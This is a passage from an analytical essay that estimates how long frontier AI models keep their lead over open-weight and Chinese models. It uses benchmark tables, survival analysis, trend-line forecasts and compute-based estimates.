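| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | ECI | 7.2 months (Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version) | same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | ECI | 4.0 months (Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version) | same model |
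| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | ECI | 9.4 months (Kimi K2.5) | same model |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | ECI | 8.4 months (Kimi K2.6) | 8.0 months (GLM-5.1) |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | CAISI | 8.5 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | same model |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | ECI, unofficial | 7.9 months (Kimi K3) | same model |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | CAISI | 6.1 months (GLM-5.2) | same model |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | ECI, unofficial | 7.1 months (Kimi K3) | same model |
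| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | ECI, unofficial | open at 5.3 months | open at 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | ECI, unofficial | open at 4.4 months | open at 4.4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | ECI, unofficial | open at 3.3 months | open at 3.3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | ECI, unofficial | open at 2.8 months | open at 2.8 months |

Rows marked "Unofficial" depend on the preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3. For leads that had not ended by 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the table gives their length on that date. Some of them have probably ended since. Epoch AI's table gives no access type for GLM-5.1, so the open-weight column lists Kimi K2.6 for GPT-5. A model that Epoch AI never tested could also have matched one of these leaders earlier.

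If a lead ends when the first open-weight or Chinese model catches up, the ECI shows nine completed leads, with a median of 7.2 months. GPT-4's lead was by far the longest. Excluding it barely changes the median but would change the mean considerably, which is one reason to prefer medians here.

A model's lead over open-weight and Chinese models also lasts longer than its time at the top of the ECI, because another American model usually overtakes it long before an open-weight or Chinese model matches its score. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 held the top spot for roughly a year and o1 for a little over three months, the second-longest time on record. Qwen3 matched o1's score about four months after o1 lost the top spot.

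Past leads suggest that a frontier model still unmatched after five months will stay ahead for about three more. Seven of the nine finished leads lasted more than five months, and the median of those seven is 7.9 months. Subtracting five from the overall median of 7.2 months would give about two, which is too short because that median includes the two leads that ended within five months.

### How firm the end dates are

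The length of most of these leads depends on how it is measured. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI measured 33 per cent for GPT-4 and 38 per cent for Meta's open-weight Llama 3-70B, which came out in April 2024. GPT-4's lead would then have lasted 13 months from its release in March 2023, or ten months from June 2023, the date of the version Epoch AI tested. Each score also has a standard error of more than three percentage points, and the gap between them is only five. Counting from June also shortens the lead on WeirdML from 16.3 months to 13, because the oldest GPT-4 version that could run that benchmark dates from that month.

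o1 is a harder case, since the yardsticks disagree about whether its lead had ended at all. On the ECI it ended in July 2025 with Qwen3. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* still had the lead open 11 months after o1-preview, and it put Qwen3 among the Chinese models that had roughly caught up with DeepSeek and gone no further.

How ties are counted affects the length of leads even more than it affected the lag. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, it counted models within one point of each other as equal. Under that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead lasted 1.1 months instead of 6.2, because it scores 130.0 in the May table and Llama 3.1-405B scores 129.05. o3's lead drops from 9.4 months to 7.5, because DeepSeek V3.2 had come within half a point of it in December 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex's lead, otherwise ongoing, would have ended. The median finished lead would be a little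 under six months.

A frontier model can also lose its lead on an overall score but keep it on the tasks a user cares about. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, the private software test. That was slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's score two months earlier and significantly below Claude Opus 4.6's.

### Why finished leads are too short on average

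Nobody knows how long ongoing leads will last, but leaving them out makes the typical lead look too short, because long leads are more likely to be ongoing.

Suppose that half of all leads last four months and the other half last 12. Among frontier models released between five and 11 months ago, every short lead has ended and every long one is still running, so the finished leads average four months when the true average is eight. The bias is worst for the newest models. For example, a lead that began in February 2026 could be counted by July only if it had lasted five months or less. A chart that plots finished leads by the frontier model's release date will therefore tend to slope downwards towards the present even if the length of leads has not changed.

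The threshold analysis of 17 benchmarks avoids this problem by dating each gap to the follower's release. A gap that was still open in January 2025 is counted in the later month when it closes, so January's data isn't incomplete without it. Every month's figure therefore includes the same kind of gaps, and today's figure can be compared fairly with earlier ones.

This method gives no direct information about leads that are still open. If followers stopped improving tomorrow, every open lead would grow by a month each month, but the method would produce no new data points. It would record the long gaps only when a follower closed them, and would then assign them to that later date. This is fine for describing the lag, but a base rate of forward leads calculated this way would leave out the leads that are open now.

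### What open cases can add

An open lead still provides information, because its final length will be at least its present age. Medical researchers call such cases *censored*, as when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. The standard way to handle them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which goes through the finished leads from shortest to longest and calculates, at each length, what share of the leads that had lasted that long ended then.

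If d_i leads end at length t_i, and n_i leads were still running just before, the estimated share of leads that last longer than t is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In an invented example of five leads, three ended after 4, 6 and 8 months, and two are ongoing after 7 and 9 months.

| Length | Leads running just before | Leads that end | Estimated share lasting longer |
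|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 8 months | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The lead still open at seven months counts as running at four and six months, then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending, so only two leads remain at eight months. The estimated share of leads still running first falls below half at eight months, which makes the median eight months. The three finished leads alone have a median of six months. Treating the open leads as if they had ended today still gives too low a figure, because the median of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 months is seven.

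The estimate assumes that a lead still open at seven months is as likely to continue as any other lead that lasted that long. It also doesn't extend beyond the range of the data. In the example, 30 per cent of leads last longer than eight months, but the data put no upper limit on how much longer.

Nobody appears to have published a Kaplan–Meier analysis of AI leads. A rough one using the ECI rows above, with nine finished leads and four open ones, leaves the median at 7.2 months. The open leads don't change it because they were all less than six months old in July, too young to tell us much about a typical length of seven months. If all four had still been open in early December, when the youngest was more than seven months old, the median would be 8.0 months. That assumption is probably too pessimistic about the followers, at least for GPT-5.3 Codex, which was only a third of a point ahead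 of Kimi K3. It may be right for Mythos Preview, since 80,000 Hours was still waiting for a Chinese model of that quality in December, eight months after the launch.

Seven to eight months is a reasonable base rate on the ECI, or about six if near-ties count as matches. I would not trust these estimates to the nearest month, and the usual formula would give a confidence interval that is too narrow, because there are only thirteen leads and they are not independent. Kimi K3 ended the leads of both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 ended those of both o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the nine finished leads are closer to seven separate events. If Moonshot had needed another month to finish K3, two of the nine would have been a month longer.

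The older cases may also be less relevant because the frontier was advancing more slowly. It has gained 14 ECI points a year only since the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained six points a year, according to Epoch AI. Later models took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, even though the frontier was hardly moving. It is doubtful that GPT-4's lead is a useful guide to the next one, but excluding cases from before September 2024 leaves only seven finished cases.

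### Does the lead halve with every generation?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reads the record much more boldly. It divides the history into three eras and finds that open-weight models matched each era's first closed model in half the time this took in the previous era. If this is right, a base rate of seven months is already out of date.

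A benchmark can only distinguish between models from its own era, so they picked a different set of benchmarks for each era. They ran most of the tests themselves.

| Era | Benchmarks | Closed model | Open-weight match | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1 | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
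| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | the same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024. The early tests consist of school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programs. The agentic tests consist of multi-step tasks in software engineering, web research and office work.

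To combine the benchmarks of an era, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result on each to 100, express every other model's score relative to it and take the plain average. GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 75.7 this way, and Llama 2-70B, the first open-weight model to come near, gets 39.9. With this method, a later release can move the date of an earlier catch-up, though this matters only in close races. Suppose a closed model scores 40 and 80 on two tests, and an open-weight model scores 50 and 68. The best results are 50 and 80, so the closed model averages 90 and the open-weight model 92.5, which counts as catching up. If a stronger model is then released that scores 100 and 80, the same two models average 70 and 67.5, and the closed model is ahead again although neither model has changed.

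It also means that points from different eras are not comparable. Cloutier and colleagues contrast an opening gap of 35.8 points in the first era with 12.1 in the second. But the second figure is the gap between o1 and DeepSeek R1, which came out four months into the era. When o1 launched, the best downloadable model was Microsoft's Phi-4, which Epoch AI found scored 20 percentage points below o1 on GPQA Diamond and 29 below on a set of hard mathematics problems.

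The claim depends mainly on the closing times. There are only three, one for each era, so they give only two ratios, and each of the three could easily be different.

The first closing time is probably too long. Llama 3-70B came out three months before Llama 3.1-405B, and in Epoch AI's tests it scored 38 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also scored slightly higher on the ECI than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If Llama 3-70B already matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first closing time is less than 14 months.

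Either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could mark the start of the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Starting with GPT-5.2 instead reduces the closing time from 8.5 months to six. Opus 4.5 was never at the frontier on the ECI, where it scores slightly below GPT-5, which was released more than three months earlier.

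The trend depends mostly on the figure for the second era. On the ECI, R1 scores nearly four points above o1-preview, which puts the closing time at 4.3 months. SemiAnalysis considers R1 still well short of o1 and counts the gap as closed only with the May 2025 update, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. If the score to beat was that of the full o1, released in December 2024, closing the gap took only 5.3 months. With either 4.3 or 5.3 months for the second era, the lead stays about the same or grows between the second era and the third, instead of halving.

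SemiAnalysis and the threshold analysis, which found that the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since, also disagree mainly about what R1 had achieved in January 2025. Their estimates of the current gap are similar. The threshold analysis puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, and SemiAnalysis, which relies mostly on public benchmarks, gets 4.8 and six months for the agentic era. A growing gap could even fit SemiAnalysis's account of the cycle. Cloutier and colleagues describe a frontier lab jumping ahead with a new kind of model, after which the others work out how it did so and narrow the gap. On that account, R1 marks a low point in the gap within one cycle, and the gap should widen again when the next cycle starts.

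Evidence from outside the three eras gives little support to halving:

- On the ECI, the finished leads that began in 2025 lasted 4.0, 9.4, 8.0, 7.9 and 7.1 months. The last three fall slightly, but nowhere near by half.
- thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that K3's unofficial ECI lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. An accelerating follower should be above it.
- CAISI's two cases fell from 8.5 months to 6.1. That is the best independent sign of a shorter lead, but the suite changed in between. The July assessment has no abstract-reasoning domain, and ARC-AGI-2 was one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst.
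- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, has the best open-weight model at a lag that is longer than either of SemiAnalysis's agentic closing times.

The newest figure fits SemiAnalysis's account better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Three months is short by any of the standards above, but it is a lag on one yardstick, not the length of a lead counted from an era's first model. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher on SemiAnalysis's own composite than Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old at the time, so that lead may have been even shorter. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, and it was more than five points ahead of K3 on the ECI.

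By every measure, open-weight models catch up faster than they did in the GPT-4 era. The evidence that the catch-up time keeps halving depends on one choice of models and tests, and the lag on the ECI has been flat enough since 2025 that seven months remains the better starting estimate for a general lead. For public coding and agent benchmarks alone, five or six months is more realistic. If the halving continued, a follower would match the first model of the next era within two to three months, but people will only agree on which model that was some time after its release.

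## Extending the followers' trend to today's frontier

A base rate of seven months gives every frontier model the same expected lead, whether it barely beat its predecessor or far surpassed all other models. A trend forecast also accounts for how many points the followers still have to gain and how fast they have been gaining them. Using such a forecast, scaling01 predicted in July 2026 that Chinese models would reach Claude Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its release, although they were only about six months behind on the same trend lines.

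### The procedure

A forecast of this kind takes five steps:

1. Choose a scale on which the target and the follower's models all have scores.
2. Fix the target's score M and its release date r.
3. Take the follower's models that set a record when they came out, and fit a straight line to their scores and dates.
4. Find the date on which the line reaches M, and count the months from r.
5. Work out how far that date would move if the scores or the slope were slightly different.

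If the fitted line is α + g·t, where g is the follower's pace in points a year, it reaches the target at date t*:

$$t^* = \frac{M - \alpha}{g}, \qquad \text{forward lead}(r) = t^* - r$$

Because the formula divides by g, any error moves the projected catch-up date further when the follower improves slowly. If the follower gains ten points a year, a one-point error in the target's score moves the date by 1.2 months.

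### The forecast for Mythos Preview

The first difficulty is that the target's score is uncertain. scaling01's unofficial estimate is 161, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166. Earlier, in May, pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* ran Epoch AI's public code on the benchmark results in Anthropic's documentation and got 160.4. Swapping a flawed coding benchmark for a better one and adding a few missing tests raised the estimate to 161.5.

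These estimates are close together, but they all rely on results that Anthropic published itself, so any error in those results would affect them all. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, is a better check. It has an ECI of 160 (158 to 165). scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training, which would explain a slightly lower score.

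scaling01 dated the target to 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, and extended three lines to 161: one for all Chinese record-setters and one each for Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Trend line | Pace (points a year) | Reaches 161 | Forward lead | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese models | about 10 | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1 to 10.6 |
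| Z.ai | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6 to 12.5 |

scaling01 states the pace only for the two companies. The "about 10" comes from a fresh fit to eight Chinese record-setters, from the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 to Kimi K3, with scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 table and scaling01's unofficial 155.5 for Kimi K3. That line rises 9.7 points a year and reaches 161 in late April 2027. This is seven weeks later than scaling01's date but well inside the interval.

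The Moonshot result can be reproduced by hand. Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on 16 July 2026, 5.5 points short of 161. At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would close that gap in 4.8 months, in the second week of December. Mythos Preview was 3.3 months old when Moonshot announced K3, so its forward lead is 8.1 months. scaling01's figure is half a month longer because scaling01 forecasts from Moonshot's trend line, and K3 scored about half a point above that line.

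But Moonshot's score rises only when it releases a better model. It announced Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro at intervals of 83, 87 and 99 days, most recently on 23 October. If K3.1 Pro gained points at the usual pace, it scores about 159 on the ECI, and Mythos Preview's lead over Moonshot would last about nine and a half months, until the next model comes in late January 2027. If K3.1 Pro already scores 161, the lead ended after six and a half months. The forecast of 8.6 months falls between those two dates, when Moonshot will probably not release a model.

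### Why 11 months and not six

Chinese models were 6.1 months behind American ones in July on scaling01's trend lines. Mythos Preview's forward lead is almost five months longer than that because Chinese models gain points more slowly than American ones and because Mythos Preview scored above the American trend.

To separate them, let a and g again be the American and Chinese paces and D the score gap, and let J be the number of points by which the target exceeds the American line when it comes out. The followers then have D + J points to gain. Since D is the lag multiplied by a,

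$$\text{forward lead} = \frac{D + J}{g} = \text{lag} \times \frac{a}{g} + \frac{J}{g}$$

Epoch AI's figure for a is 14 points a year, so a lag of 6.1 months corresponds to 7.1 points. For J, pointestimate calculated that a model with an ECI of 161 in early April was 1.6 months ahead of the trend, which is 1.9 points. Chinese models therefore had nine points to gain, which would take 11 months at 9.8 points a year, almost exactly the slope of the fresh fit.

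| Part of the forward lead | Months |
|---|---|
| Lag on the trend lines | 6.1 |
| Extra time because the Chinese pace is slower | 2.6 |
| Extra time because Mythos Preview was above the American trend | 2.3 |
| Total | 11.0 |

The split is rough. It uses the lag for July, which would have been a little shorter in April because the lines are diverging. The size of the jump is also uncertain, ranging from one month behind the trend to four months ahead of it.

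The jump of 1.6 months is much smaller than the one on a chart Anthropic published, where Mythos Preview was, by pointestimate's reading, five to seven months ahead of trend. That chart showed only Anthropic's models, and other American developers had been ahead of those. A six-month jump over the whole American frontier would have added almost nine months to the forward lead instead of 2.3, because Chinese models, which improve more slowly, would have had to make up seven extra points.

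GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 16 days after Mythos Preview, is a useful comparison because it had no such jump. Its score of 159.4 is close to what the American trend predicted. By the same hand calculation, Moonshot would match it around 25 October 2026, 6.1 months after its release. That is as long as the past lag, because Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year is also nearly the American pace.

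Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than China as a whole because they started from further back. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 141, while Alibaba's Qwen3 already had 145.8. A year later Moonshot held the Chinese record, so its steep trend line includes a period of catching up with Alibaba that it can't repeat.

However, China's best model is by definition at least as good as Moonshot's, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China does too, and the March date is too late. The forecasts therefore contradict each other, and scaling01 does not say which to prefer. A reasonable compromise is to start from the score Kimi K3 actually reached and apply the slower national pace, which gives early February 2027, a forward lead of ten months.

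### How uncertain the dates are

scaling01's intervals reflect uncertainty about the trend lines only. For the target, scaling01 used exactly 161 throughout, although the score could plausibly be anything from 158 to 166. Moving the target within that range changes the forward lead more than the published intervals do:

| Mythos Preview's true score | Lead over Moonshot (from K3, at 13.8 points a year) | Lead over the Chinese trend (at 9.8 points a year) |
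|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5.5 months | 7.3 months |
| 160 (same as Fable 5) | 7.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 161 | 8.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 166 | 12.4 months | 17.1 months |

If the errors in the target and in the line are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. On the upper side, 3.4 months from the line and 6.1 from the target combine to seven months. On the lower side, 2.3 and 3.7 months combine to 4.3. The interval for the Chinese trend is then about seven to 18 months instead of nine to 14. This is probably a bit too wide, because some errors in the ECI affect all recent models in the same way and cancel out of the comparison, but it is closer to the truth than an interval that treats an estimated score as known.

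The company lines also rest on few models, so a small error in one score can shift the forecast by months. A line through four Z.ai models, from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.1 in April 2026, has a slope of 16.2 points a year, the same as scaling01's. GLM-4.6 has the least certain score of the four, which Epoch AI estimates at 141.4, with an interval from 133 to 147. If its true score were two points higher, Z.ai's pace would fall to 12.4 points a year, and the line would reach 161 in late March instead of late December.

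scaling01 also knew which companies had done well before drawing the lines. Moonshot and Z.ai stand out because their year went well, as scaling01 concedes in discussing the Artificial Analysis index. In January 2025 the obvious choice would have been DeepSeek, which had just set two Chinese records within four weeks. Its best score then rose by 7.5 points in the ten months to December, less than nine points a year. That was slower than the national pace, and by January 2026 Moonshot had overtaken it.

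A straight line also doesn't allow for a change of pace. scaling01 counts one clear break in about five years, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and possibly another in November 2025, when models became much better at long tasks. Breaks like these can make a forecast badly wrong. Chinese models first passed GPT-4's score of 126 in May 2024, and R1 reached 139 in January 2025. A forecaster who extended that pace of 19 points a year would have expected a Chinese model to reach GPT-5's score of 150 by August 2025, but the first one to do so arrived nearly eight months later.

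Between breaks, the method does better. Suppose that in December 2025 a forecaster had fitted a line to four Chinese record-setters of that year: R1, its May update, the July version of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2. The slope would have been 9.1 points a year, and the line would have given these dates:

| Target | Forecast date of a Chinese match | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 (GLM-5.1) | 19 days too early |
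| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 August 2026 | 16 July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 19 days too late |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 3 September 2026 | 16 July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 7 weeks too late |

That accuracy is impressive for a trend line based on four data points, but it is partly luck. Without R1, the line would have predicted the match with Gemini 3 Pro in late October, more than three months too late. The backtest also uses scores from the May 2026 edition of the ECI, which weren't available in December, and K3's score is still unofficial. Even so, it seems fair to expect an error of one to three months over half a year if the trend holds.

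### Catching up with a model and catching up with the frontier

On scaling01's ECI trend lines, Chinese models match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027 but never catch up with American models, because the American frontier keeps moving. Qian's remark that China is nowhere close to catching up is about that moving frontier. Someone worried about one dangerous capability needs the date when Chinese models reach a fixed level, which is much sooner.

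The Artificial Analysis index gives a different result for the moving frontier. Because scores on this index can't go above 100, scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's scores. The Chinese curve overtakes the American one in late 2027. Among individual companies, Moonshot's projected score overtakes Anthropic's as early as February 2027.

For the curves to cross, the Chinese one has to be steeper even after allowing for the ceiling of 100. If Chinese models repeated American progress after a constant delay, the two curves would converge near 100 but never cross. scaling01 checked this by transforming each score x into ln(x/(100 − x)), which stretches the scale near both ends and turns an S-curve into a straight line. On this scale, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American companies.

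scaling01 nevertheless doubts the crossing, because Chinese companies may be improving faster at the well-known tests in this index than in general. The ECI shows no catch-up of this kind and is the better basis for a forecast about general capability.

On a single skill, today's lead can last for a much shorter or longer time than either index implies. In Arena's front-end coding ranking, Kimi K3 ended Claude Fable 5's lead over Chinese models after only 37 days. But The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39 per cent of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, when some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

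Artificial Analysis also keeps changing its index, which makes old forecasts of its scores hard to check. Franzen reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open-weight models in September, with a score of 46. To compare that score with the curve scaling01 fitted in July, one must first recalculate the older models' scores.

### The same calculation on CAISI's scale

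GPT-5.5's measured score of 1260 points on CAISI's scale can serve as the target. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's forward lead is the 460-point gap divided by the rate at which Chinese models' scores are rising.

CAISI drew a trend line for Chinese models in its chart but did not state the slope. It says the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which suggests that the two trend lines are about parallel, so the American pace can be used to estimate the Chinese one. GPT-5 performs about as well as V4 Pro, so its score was near 800 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, a gain of about 200 points in six months, or 400 a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the pace is about 650 points a year.

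| Chinese pace (points a year) | GPT-5.5's forward lead | Date of the match |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18.4 months | early November 2027 |
| 400 | 13.8 months | mid-June 2027 |
| 650 | 8.5 months | early January 2027 |

Adding CAISI's eight-month lag to GPT-5.5's release date is a sound way to forecast when followers will match it only if GPT-5.5 was on the American trend. The result would be late December 2026. But a line through GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 would have been at about 1084 points in late April, and GPT-5.5 was some 176 points above that. At 400 points a year, this jump adds more than five months to the catch-up time, just as Mythos Preview's jump lengthens its lead on the ECI.

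Whether GPT-5.5 was above trend depends on which models are used to fit the trend line, and three American scores are too few to tell a jump from a faster pace. The errors in the two scores matter much less, because CAISI gives each a margin of 28 points, and together these move the date by little more than a month.

CAISI's only later result for a Chinese model is its July finding that GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so Chinese models were probably still below 1000 points in June. This fits a forecast that they will match GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2027 better than a forecast that they will do so in December. But it is a single result from a revised set of tests.

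### What has happened since

Elon Musk and Jie Tang, co-founder of Z.ai, made dated forecasts before scaling01 did. In June 2026 Musk wrote that China would probably have a model in the class of Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long" (Morales 2026, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*). Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, also took Tang to mean that China would match it before the end of 2026.

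Musk's forecast implies a forward lead of seven to ten months from Fable 5's release on 9 June, and Tang's implies less than seven months. Tang has an obvious interest in predicting a short lead, but both forecasts are compatible with the trend lines. At Moonshot's pace, Fable 5's score of 160 would be matched in mid-November 2026, and on the Chinese trend in late January 2027. Neither man named a test that would settle whether his forecast had come true.

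On the Artificial Analysis family of tests, Tang's prediction came true two months before its deadline. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of K3 that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists it in fourth place overall, with 55 points.

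The comparison with Fable 5 itself comes from Raschka's tracker, which uses a fixed version of the tests, the Progress Index v1, so that scores from different months are comparable. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tracker, K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released the weights. The tracker identifies the earliest public closed model with at least the same score. This was Fable 5.1, from September, so the original Fable 5 must score lower than K3.1 Pro. Fable 5's lead on this index therefore lasted at most 4.5 months to the announcement of K3.1 Pro, or 4.9 months to the release of its weights on 4 November.

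Fable 5.1's own lead lasted only 64 days, from its release on 1 September until Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up on 4 November. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the time as "within 93 days", but that figure is the lag on 3 December, the date of Raschka's assessment, counted from Fable 5.1's release.

This does not show that a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview on general capability. Before Epoch AI's first results, scaling01 collected guesses at Kimi K3's ECI that ranged from 156 to 159, and all of them were too high. K3.1 Pro's Artificial Analysis score does not show this either. The model also used 150 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) to reach that score, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and the trend lines do not account for token use.

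Other Chinese releases from the autumn look further from the target. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, pointestimate lists Mythos Preview at 56.8 per cent without web search. The November version of DeepSeek's low-priced V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 per cent without tools, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. With search and code tools it scored 63.9 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Tencent acknowledged that its new Hy4 still lags in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks, and Alibaba released the preview of Qwen4-Max without benchmark scores.

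In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* read Tang's promise as covering Mythos Preview too, but said he might be off by a few months. An error of that size now looks about right. In December, 80,000 Hours was still waiting for a model that matched Mythos Preview, so the lead has already outlasted the seven-month base rate, unless K3.1 Pro turns out to be better than its trend predicts.

The forecasts that Chinese developers will take the lead look weaker than they did in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, while EconoTimes put the gap to the best closed models at 11 to 12 points a week later. The two reports probably used different versions of the index or different model settings. On Raschka's fixed version, Fable 5.2 leads 368 to 337. With either gap, Moonshot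 would need an unusually large improvement to pass Anthropic in February. The forecast for late 2027 depends on Chinese developers regaining the faster pace they had in the year before Kimi K3.

The ECI forecasts for Mythos Preview will resolve first. Moonshot's 90 per cent interval ends on 22 February 2027, which gives Moonshot time for one more release at its usual pace. Z.ai's interval ends on 21 April and the interval for all Chinese models on 18 June.

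## Estimating catch-up from its causes: compute, distillation and imitation

All three forecasts assume that whatever helped Chinese developers progress until July 2026 will continue. Up to then, they rented American chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American models, and the slopes of the trend lines include the effects of both. If some of this help stops, the change will appear in a trend line only after several weaker models have come out, by which time the forecast will already be wrong.

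A causal estimate of the lag starts with how much computing power, or *compute*, each side has, converts the difference into months, and subtracts the time followers recover by learning from the leader. If a government cuts off a source of chips, a forecaster can update the compute figure and leave the other inputs unchanged. The main weakness is the conversion into months, which nobody has measured directly.

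### From a compute advantage to months

More compute lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they get the same result with fewer calculations. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year and that the follower has R times less of it. The lag is then the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R:

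$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If G is 10, a tenfold advantage equals 12 months and a hundredfold advantage equals 24. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months.

Both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours rely on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. As ChinaTalk reports it, the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the US about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, leaving a lag of about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is equivalent because it would shrink the US compute advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, half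 as large on a log scale.

The growth rate behind the estimate follows from the 16 and the 13:

$$G = 16^{12/13} \approx 13$$

Effective compute would therefore have to grow about 13-fold a year, which agrees with published growth rates. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to five-fold a year and that better algorithms were adding a factor of about three, for a combined 12- to 15-fold a year. The algorithmic part is much less certain. Epoch AI's interval for it runs from a little under two-fold to a little over five-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage could correspond to a lead of about ten and a half to 16 months.

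IFP has also published a different mapping from compute advantage to lead. In its August 2026 report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the American compute advantage at about ten times and the lead at about eight months. They cite an unnamed US industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven months. A tenfold advantage would then give a 15-month lead without distillation, which is longer than the other estimate gives for a 16-fold advantage. For the formula to produce 15 months, effective compute would have to grow only 6.3 times a year.

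The numbers fit together only loosely, but they don't contradict each other, because the August report does not claim that compute explains the whole 15 months. The report's most ambitious scenario fits the formula better. According to the Institute for Progress, tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and add "several months" to the lead, which in the best case could exceed two years. Going from 15 months to more than two years would take at least nine more months, and the formula gives almost 11 for a tenfold increase at a growth rate of 13.

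Estimates of the US compute advantage differ even more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used a factor of five. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.
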